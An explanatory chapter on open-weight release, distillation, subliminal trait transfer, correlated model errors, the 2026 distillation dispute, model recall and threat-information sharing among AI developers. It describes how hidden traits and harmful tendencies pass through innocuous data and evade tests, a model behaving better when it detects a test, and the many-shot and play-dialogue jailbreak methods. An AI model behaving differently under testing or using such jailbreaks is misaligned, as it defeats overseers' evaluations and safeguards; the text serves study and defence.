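A released model is a set of files that contain the weights and describe how the network connects them. On the recipient's computer it behaves as it did for its developer, apart from small differences in software and settings. The recipient can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

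W = W₀ + (α / r) BA.

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r is their width, and α scales their effect. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition with r = 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the block itself. The developer can publish the addition as a small file, but it works only with the original model.

Distillation copies no weights. The second developer sends prompts to a teacher model, records the answers and trains a student model to give similar ones. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) is the student's, a common measure of the gap that training should close is

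D = Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

which is zero when the two models agree on every token. Suppose a teacher completes "My favourite animal is the" with "owl" 60% of the time and "cat" 40% of the time. A single written answer gives the student only "owl", while the probabilities also reveal how close "cat" came.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate in general, although most of the article is a complaint about companies that used it on Anthropic's models without permission.

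### What weights and tests can tell a recipient

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many technology companies, compares open-weight models with open-source software, which programmers everywhere can study and improve. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, argues that the comparison fails because people who download weights get tens of billions of numbers, which they can use and alter but can't read line by line as programmers read source code. The letter's case for safety therefore depends on testing.

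The effect of each weight depends on many others and on the prompt, and nobody can try every prompt. A small language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

Many developers publish the weights with a model card, a document that describes how they trained the model, what they intend it for and how it performed in tests. Recipients can repeat the tests on their own copy. They usually can't check the card's account of the training data, because the weights contain no list of it. Fine-tuning produces a different model, which needs new tests.

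A clean test result also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of all requests, the chance that n random requests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 requests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%. For a service with a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but an attacker will look for requests that differ from those tested.

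### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass a teacher model's traits to a student through data that has nothing to do with those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. A developer can therefore inspect every answer before training on it and still miss the traits being passed on.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists without giving it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often chooses cats. Cloud and colleagues also observed the effect with computer code and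 written reasoning in place of numbers, and with harmful tendencies as well as animal preferences.

A made-up model with only two weights, a and b, shows how a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's outputs even when they never mention it. The model's answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. The teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 makes it like owls and also changes its number answer to 1. The student then trains only to answer 1. Ordinary training moves both its weights equally, so they stop at a = b = 0.5. The student now gives the right number and has half the teacher's liking for owls, though its training data contained nothing about owls.

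A student model of a different make might compute its number answer as a − b. Training it to answer 1 leads to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so it comes to dislike owls. The numbers pass on the teacher's preference only if both models connect numbers and owls in a similar way.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for models that share their starting weights. If the teacher differs only slightly from that starting point, and the student takes one small training step on the teacher's outputs, then under suitable conditions

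Δ_student · Δ_teacher ≥ 0,

where each Δ is the change in that model's weights. The student therefore doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In their experiments, traits did not pass between models with independent starting weights. This suggested that teacher and student must share a base model, the trained model from which developers make both.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, investigated what the student learns from the teacher. They recorded the teacher's internal activity with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference to find the direction in which the instruction pushes the model. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activity as it wrote number lists, students trained on the lists acquired almost none of the preference. The method also helped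 predict which animal preferences would transfer. Pushing the model in the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change its answers, and students did not acquire those preferences either. A direction taken from one company's model was little help in predicting another model's number lists, which fits the idea that the effect needs a shared base.

Later experiments weakened that condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used pairs of small models that shared all, some or none of their starting weights and training data. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

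| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, and a real developer would probably notice that damage. But in another set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation, so the result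 may matter more in practice. Both sets mostly tested harmless preferences, and most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. But Tang and colleagues obtained it by training all the weights of one small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

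The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. With Qwen's default prompt, only 0.9% did, down from 8.9% before the training. A tester who used only the default prompt would therefore have missed the preference.

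Testing the teacher has limits too. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the preference appeared in the teachers' training documents. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different trait, such as a preference for another colour. A developer choosing a teacher should therefore ask how it was trained as well as how it behaves. Other research in 2026 found that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

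### When many models make the same mistake

Developers who build on the same weights, or on the same teacher model's answers, may also share the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

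A company might use a second model to check the first and investigate whenever they disagree. When both models are wrong, they would disagree two times in three if their mistakes were random, but only two times in five at the rate on the first leaderboard.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong, and on some of these they all gave the same answer.

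Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. The comparison with random ranking overstates the models' effect, because all the firms were filling the same job and careful human recruiters would also have rejected some of the same people.

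Common origins explain only part of the agreement. On the larger leaderboard, after Kim and colleagues allowed for differences such as accuracy, models with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and models from the same company about 7 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Some questions have a tempting wrong option that would mislead most people too, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to share an error.

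A shared base also has the advantage that one repair can help everyone who uses it. Suppose 50 companies have built products on the same model, and an engineer at one of them finds a phrase that switches off its safeguards. If the engineer publishes a repair, the other 49 companies can start from it. But an attacker who finds the phrase can also try it on all 50 products. Each company still has to hear about the repair, apply it to a version of the model it may have altered, and test the result. The benefit of a common base therefore depends on how quickly news of a repair reaches the companies, and no study seems to have weighed this benefit against the harm from common errors.

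### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

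Anthropic argues that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. This is plausible because a student model trained on answers about programming may see few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request. But the companies making the complaint also lose business when a rival catches up cheaply. Anthropic identified the companies it accuses from network addresses, account data and reports from partners, most of which outsiders cannot inspect.

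In response, Anthropic began sharing technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud providers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three American companies were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

The US government joined the complaint in September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, the three Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Some of its details are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it distilled include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have combined several campaigns or got the dates wrong, but the discrepancy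 doesn't refute the general accusation.

The agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altered answers would make distillation less rewarding, but an honest customer whose use resembled distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

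China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common way for AI models to learn from each other and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Those models are open to companies everywhere, so the comparison does not address Anthropic's main objection, that the Chinese companies broke its terms and used false accounts.

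The signatories of the July open letter also defend distillation as a standard technique. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they want narrow laws against unlawful copying and no sweeping restrictions on distillation. Huxiu objects that the letter does not define the boundary between unlawful copying and legitimate distillation. That boundary is the hardest part of the dispute, since Anthropic also accepts distillation in general.

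They argue more broadly that open weights strengthen competition, let organisations keep control of their data, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They also argue that closed models can be misused or fail without outsiders noticing, as Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development*. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open-weight models also help activists resist authoritarian governments.

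Commercial interests probably influenced who signed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the first 25 signatories did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which sell access to closed models. Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to people who run open or closed models. OpenAI signed later, and Microsoft now counts more than 270 signatories.

### Withdrawing a model and its derivatives

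The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. A small invented case shows how hard. A company releases a model, M, and six months later discovers that a certain phrase makes it write insecure program code. By then M has four derivatives:

```
M, the released model
├── unchanged copy on a hospital's server
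├── university's LoRA addition for legal work
│   └── M and the addition, merged and compressed, on 500 phones
└── another company's student, trained on M's answers
```

| Derivative | After the company delists M | Who would receive a revocation notice | What a recall would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's copy | Keeps running | The hospital, if the company knows it has a copy | Deleting the copy |
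| University's addition | Works for anyone who still has M | The university, if its page names M | Withdrawing the addition or training it again on a repaired model |
| Phone version | Keeps running | Phone owners, if the app's publisher passes the notice on | Replacing the file on all 500 phones |
| Student model | Keeps running | The other company, if it has disclosed its use of M | Retraining without M's answers, then replacing every copy of the student |

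The student is the hardest to deal with because it contains none of M's original files. It may not have the fault, if nothing in M's answers passed it on. Subliminal learning makes it difficult to rule out the fault by reading those answers, especially if the student started from the same base model as M. The other company would have to test the student with the phrase, preferably with several system prompts.

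If the company had kept M on its own servers, it could have switched M off for all customers at once, but a student model distilled from M's answers would have kept working.

The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 went largely as the table would predict for an unchanged copy. A Microsoft research team released the model's weights, then took them down within about a day because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files, and copies soon appeared on Hugging Face under their accounts. The team had used the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence, so it could not withdraw permission to use them. It had skipped a test but reported no specific fault, so people who kept their copies had little information for deciding whether to stop using them.

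Research on machine unlearning aims to remove a fault or a piece of dangerous knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact, which would make a recall less disruptive. Many methods train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but the knowledge behind them may survive in the weights. In a 2024 experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, so most of the knowledge had still been there. Anyone who has the weights can attempt such retraining, so the weakness is particularly serious for open models. Similarly, repairing the robot policies that learned to topple cups improved their behaviour but left traces of the withdrawn recordings.

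Distillation may be a better method. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn something, then partly scrambled the weights of a copy and trained that copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model learned the harmless behaviour, and the unwanted ability was much harder to restore. In some of their tests it resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never trained on the unwanted material, and it took 60 to 80% of the computation needed to train such a model from scratch. That is still a lot of computation for a large model. The method also doesn't change copies already in use, so the hospital and the phone owners would each have to install the new weights.

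## How companies share cyber-threat data

American banks have shared cyber-threat data since 1999, a practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took up in 2026 when they began exchanging signs of distillation. Banks compete for customers, but the same criminals attack all of them. A fraudulent website that one bank spots may target another bank's customers the next day.

Companies share much of their cyber-threat data through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes them as central hubs for organisations in a sector such as water, finance or healthcare. Typically, a member that detects an attack sends the details to the centre, whose staff pass them to the other members, leaving out the sender's name if the sender prefers. Most ISACs are private bodies that charge membership fees and decide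 whom to admit.

The members mainly exchange indicators, which are signs that help a company recognise an attack, such as the address of a fraudulent website. Like RoboEarth's hinge measurements, indicators are easy to share because they don't depend on the recipient's system. A bank can search its records for a web address straight away, whatever software it uses. Flaws in AI systems are harder to share because a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may not work on another, and the recipient has to try it to find out.

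### One record, from creation to revocation

Companies write indicators in a common format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), so software can exchange them automatically. STIX began as a specification from the US Department of Homeland Security. In June 2021, members of OASIS, an international standards body, approved STIX version 2.1 along with TAXII, a standard for sending the records between computers (OASIS, 2021).

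Here is an invented, simplified record. North Bank has noticed emails that promise a parcel refund and link to what looks like a copy of its login page. The web address ends in ".example", an ending reserved for illustrations, so it cannot lead to a real site.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | The record describes a sign of an attack |
| id | indicator--17 | The same in every version of the record |
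| created_by_ref | North Bank | The source |
| pattern | parcel-refund.example | What software should look for |
| confidence | 70 | How sure North Bank is, from 0 to 100 |
| valid_from | 2 March 2026 | When to start using the record |
| valid_until | 2 June 2026 | When to stop using it |
| object_marking_refs | TLP:GREEN | Recipients may share it within their community but not publish it |
| modified | 2 March 2026, 09:00 | When North Bank made this version |
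| revoked | false | North Bank still considers the record valid |

South Bank's email filter downloads the record. It blocks any address with a confidence of 60 or more, so South Bank's customers stop receiving emails that link to the address in the record. The confidence of 70 is North Bank's own estimate, and a more cautious bank might have chosen 40 from the same evidence. A source may also leave out its name, and recipients then can't take its past accuracy into account.

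The validity dates limit the damage from old records. Criminals change addresses often, and an honest business may later buy an abandoned one. In June the filter can drop the record without anyone sending a notice. The sharing restriction is weaker. It comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use, and the label cannot prevent an employee from posting the record online.

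On 16 March, North Bank discovers that the address belongs to a real parcel company with a badly designed refund page. It sends out a new version of the record with the same id, a later "modified" time and "revoked" set to true. Under the current standard (OASIS, 2025), only the creator of a record may revoke it, and revocation is permanent, so North Bank would have to create a new record if it changed its mind again. Anyone who republishes a record unchanged must keep its id, so the revocation also applies to those copies, provided their holders receive the new version.

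Revocation means that holders should stop relying on a record, but the standard "does not address how implementations should handle revoked data", so South Bank must decide what to do next. A sensible filter would stop blocking the address, but South Bank would be wise to keep the record so that it can find the genuine refund emails that the filter blocked over the past two weeks. Revocation also cannot make people forget a record, so an employee who read the first version may go on distrusting the parcel company for years.

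Revocation also does not cover altered copies. Suppose a third company, West Bank, had added its own observations to the record. The rules require West Bank to give the altered record a new id, which makes West Bank its creator, so North Bank cannot revoke it. OASIS recommends that West Bank link the new record to the original so that its software can detect the revocation and flag the copy, but the link is optional. If West Bank had also trained a fraud detector on its records, it would have the same problem as the owner of a robot policy trained on bad recordings.

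Even so, RoboEarth had no equivalent of the "revoked" field.

### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that shares a record pays for the work, while other companies get most of the benefit. In this example with made-up numbers, companies A and B have each detected one attack that the other has not seen. Receiving the other company's record is worth 5, and sharing a record costs 2, of which 0.5 is staff time and 1.5 is the expected cost of legal trouble. Each cell lists A's result first.

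| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 2 by sharing and nothing by withholding. A does better by withholding in both cases, and so does B. In this free-rider problem, both withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared.

Reciprocity can change the outcome if the companies expect to meet the same choice every month. Suppose that each stops sharing for good once the other has withheld a record. Let b be the value of receiving a record, c the cost of sharing one, and δ the probability that the exchange is still running the following month. A company that always shares can expect (b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) in total, or (b − c) / (1 − δ). A company that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore better if

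δ > c / b,

which here is 2/5. If both companies think the exchange has more than a 40% chance of surviving each month, they can afford to cooperate.

A centre can also set a membership rule that only contributors receive anything. A then earns 0 by withholding, even when B shares, so A prefers to share as long as it expects B to do the same. Like reciprocity, this rule is hard to enforce, because A and the centre may never learn that B has withheld a record of an attack only B knew about. B could also satisfy the rule by sending something worthless.

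If legal protection removes the 1.5 for legal trouble, sharing costs only 0.5. A company still does slightly better in a single month by withholding, with 5 rather than 4.5, so protection alone does not solve the problem. But the threshold for reciprocity falls from 40% to 10%, so companies can cooperate even when they doubt that the exchange will last.

Early economic research on ISACs reached similar conclusions. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published a model in which sharing let companies achieve the same security for less money, but without an incentive to share, each company tried to rely on the others' spending. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found in a 2005 model that sharing was more valuable in industries where products competed more closely. That is encouraging for AI developers, whose products compete very closely. However, the result comes from a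 mathematical model, and a safety finding could reveal more about a company's product than the address of a fraudulent website does.

### The 2015 Act and its repeated expiry

The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which reduced the legal risk of sharing cyber-threat data. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the federal government or with each other. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, so company lawyers tend to worry when rivals regularly exchange information. The exemption covers threat data that companies share for security purposes, but does not allow them to fix prices or exchange customer lists.

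Sharing under the Act is voluntary. Besides indicators, it covers defensive measures, such as a filter rule that stops a particular attack. Federal guidelines require agencies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. RoboEarth's maps of homes would have needed the same safeguard.

The antitrust exemption may have changed less than it seems to, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Still, a company's lawyers will prefer a statute to a policy statement that a later administration could withdraw.

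The statute has also proved fragile. It expired on 30 September 2025. The bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown extended it from 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* Congress has since renewed it through short extensions in funding bills, most recently to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Accounts differ on how often the Act has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes of "a handful".

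On 8 December the Act was three days from expiring. That day the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and also extend the Act, but neither chamber had passed it.

Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to sharing threat data. The Trump administration wants a renewal for several years, and industry groups want one until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He will support a long renewal only if it also bars the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA. Senator Maggie Hassan,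 who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is likely to take over the committee in 2027, which should improve the prospects for renewal.

The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat data, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is plausible, since existing members already have their contracts and software, while a newcomer would have to pay for both without knowing whether the protection will last until spring.

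Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act for AI. Its definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but he would add terms such as distillation attacks. Some safety findings fit the Act even less well. If a company discovers that its model behaves better when it detects a test, other developers would want to know, but a court might not treat the finding as cyber-threat information because no one has attacked anything.

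### How the government's own exchange performed

In 2016 CISA, the agency, set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators between companies and government departments in machine-readable form. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, from the audit office of Congress, credits the Act with making such tools possible. Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the service several times, most recently in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which gives these figures:

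| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 report covered the decline in participants and shared data up to 2022. According to The Record, the inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute data. The report attributed the drop in data volume largely to one federal agency, which had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns.

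The yearly figures support treating these as two separate problems. Participation halved between 2020 and 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. In 2022 the number of participants fell by only 15, but the volume fell by about nine million, roughly what the one agency had been contributing.

The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than four million items each to the collection for federal agencies and the public one. It supplied 89% of the public collection that year. Some items may have been counted twice. If the platform leaves, the total will collapse again.

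The free-rider problem could explain why a few contributors supply nearly all the data, because participants can use the service without contributing much. The inspector general does not give this as the cause, however, and the imbalance could also arise without free riding. A security platform with many customers detects far more attacks than a single hospital does, so it would supply most of the data even if every participant shared all it had.

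It is harder to tell whether the service prevented attacks. The inspector general surveyed 135 participants, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and they called the service useful and effective, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The number of indicators is also a poor measure, because a million outdated addresses are worth less than one that criminals are using today. In a plan to modernise the service, CISA acknowledged that security staff now care more about context and precision than about volume and speed.

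That plan would bring CISA's threat data together on a new platform called Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. Defense Daily's *CISA Solicits For Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Platform* reports that the agency has asked companies to bid for a first version. AIS costs about $1 million a month, which came to more than $100,000 for each participant in 2024. In 2025, CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

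CISA has fewer people to do this work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and May 2026, although it was planning to hire more than 300 people. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts. AIS still has a budget, unlike RoboEarth's database after its grant ended, but it also depends on routine work that is easy to cut.

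### A centre for AI companies

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan gave the job to Homeland Security, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. A hospital could use it to learn about a weakness in a model also used by banks and water companies, which belong to other ISACs.

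In early 2026 the centre existed only as a draft memo circulating among government departments. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timeline. He wanted to settle the design first so that companies would not feel the need to set up a separate group later. The government also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies might already have, and the largest AI developers have their own exchange in the Frontier Model Forum. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have announced a launch.

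The US government has created other bodies in the meantime. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with volunteers from the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and confirm those found. This is useful now that AI systems can find vulnerabilities quickly, but it overlaps only partly with the work of the AI-ISAC, which would also deal with weaknesses in AI models themselves.

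The White House has since set up an AI task force as well. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been missing from public discussions of the task force, and that experts expect its absence to make cooperation with infrastructure operators harder. Those operators already know CISA, which oversees eight of the 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure.

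AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors designated by the US government. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it in August 2026, with CISA in charge. AI companies could then receive government threat intelligence and help after attacks, often free of charge. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to gain this status eventually but predicts that departments will fight over which one leads.

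Even if the AI-ISAC opens, AI companies will have the same reasons as A and B to hold back. Membership rules or a renewed Act could help, but a company deciding in December 2026 whether to join would not know the rules or whether the Act would still protect it a week later.

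## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange between rival developers

In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses and dangers in their models, without waiting for the government to open a centre. The exchange is voluntary and runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body to which all six belong.

From its launch in July 2023, the Forum had a mandate to set up such a channel. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the companies spent the year before the announcement deciding what members could share and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the Forum arranged briefings on research that members were publishing anyway, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

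A jailbreak that Anthropic published in 2024 shows why rivals would want a warning. In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real question at the end. A handful of these exchanges had little effect, but after a few hundred, models from several companies tended to continue the pattern and answer. Many jailbreaks work on only one company's model, but this one exploited the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which all the models had. Anthropic told other developers about it before publishing.

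### What members may tell each other

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a way of planting harmful examples in a model's training data. A threat is an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it. For example, a member could share the network addresses of an attacker who had tried to steal its model's weights.

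Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model may have them while working exactly as its developer intended. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Anthropic's Mythos had recently become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A company that got such a result from an unreleased model could warn the others that their next models might do the same. There seems to be no public record of whether Anthropic did so.

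The information must be specific to the most advanced AI models. An email that tries to trick an OpenAI employee into revealing a password belongs with an ordinary ISAC. The Forum also focuses on serious risks to national security and public safety, so a chatbot that gives bad tax advice would probably not qualify. But a member could probably share the discovery that its model behaves better when it detects a test, even if the 2015 Act does not cover such a finding.

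The Forum says the agreement enables members to share, which suggests that sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious flaw may not have to tell anyone.

### Nine permitted uses

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of what recipients may do with shared information:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Recognise attacks and build up profiles of the attackers |
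| Safe development of models | Change its training methods to make models safer |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures against particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study how to develop AI responsibly and evaluate it independently |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
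| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect misuse, break-ins and abnormal behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

All nine uses must serve safety or security. A member that receives a rival's collection of difficult biology questions may use it to test for dangerous knowledge, but not to make its own model better at biology.

The entry on safe development explicitly allows members to use shared information when they generate synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, to close known safety gaps. In an invented example, Company A finds that its model will explain how to disable a burglar alarm if the user asks for the explanation as dialogue in a play. It shares 50 prompts of this kind. Company B tries them on its own model, and 12 work. B then has a model write 5,000 variations, each with a reply that helps with the scene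 but leaves out the working instructions. It fine-tunes its model on them and tests the result with new prompts. These should include harmless scenes, to check that the model hasn't simply learned to refuse requests for help with plays.

By then, A's finding has influenced B's weights. Suppose A later realises five of its 50 prompts were legitimate questions from locksmiths, which its software had wrongly flagged. B's model may have learned to refuse locksmiths, and a corrected list from A would not change that. B would have to retrain the model or revert to an earlier version, much like the robot owner whose policy had learned from recordings with the wrong hinge radius.

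Permission to train also makes the limits on use harder to enforce. Suppose A shares 1,000 difficult hacking tasks so that other members can test for dangerous abilities. If B trained a model to solve them, the model would probably get better at hacking, and its score on those tasks would no longer be a fair measure of its ability. An audit like the one that detected withdrawn recordings in robot policies might reveal that B had trained on the tasks. But B would have to give the auditors access to its model, and it could still claim that it had trained on the tasks to close a safety gap.

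### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single jailbreak because a company can run the whole collection against its model after every change to check whether an old weakness has returned.

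The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus enters a cell, for example, may come from a biology student or from someone planning an attack. The guidance covers how models should respond and comes with datasets for testing them. This is useful because a company that handles such questions alone has to guess how strict its competitors will be, and may worry about losing customers if its model refuses more often than theirs.

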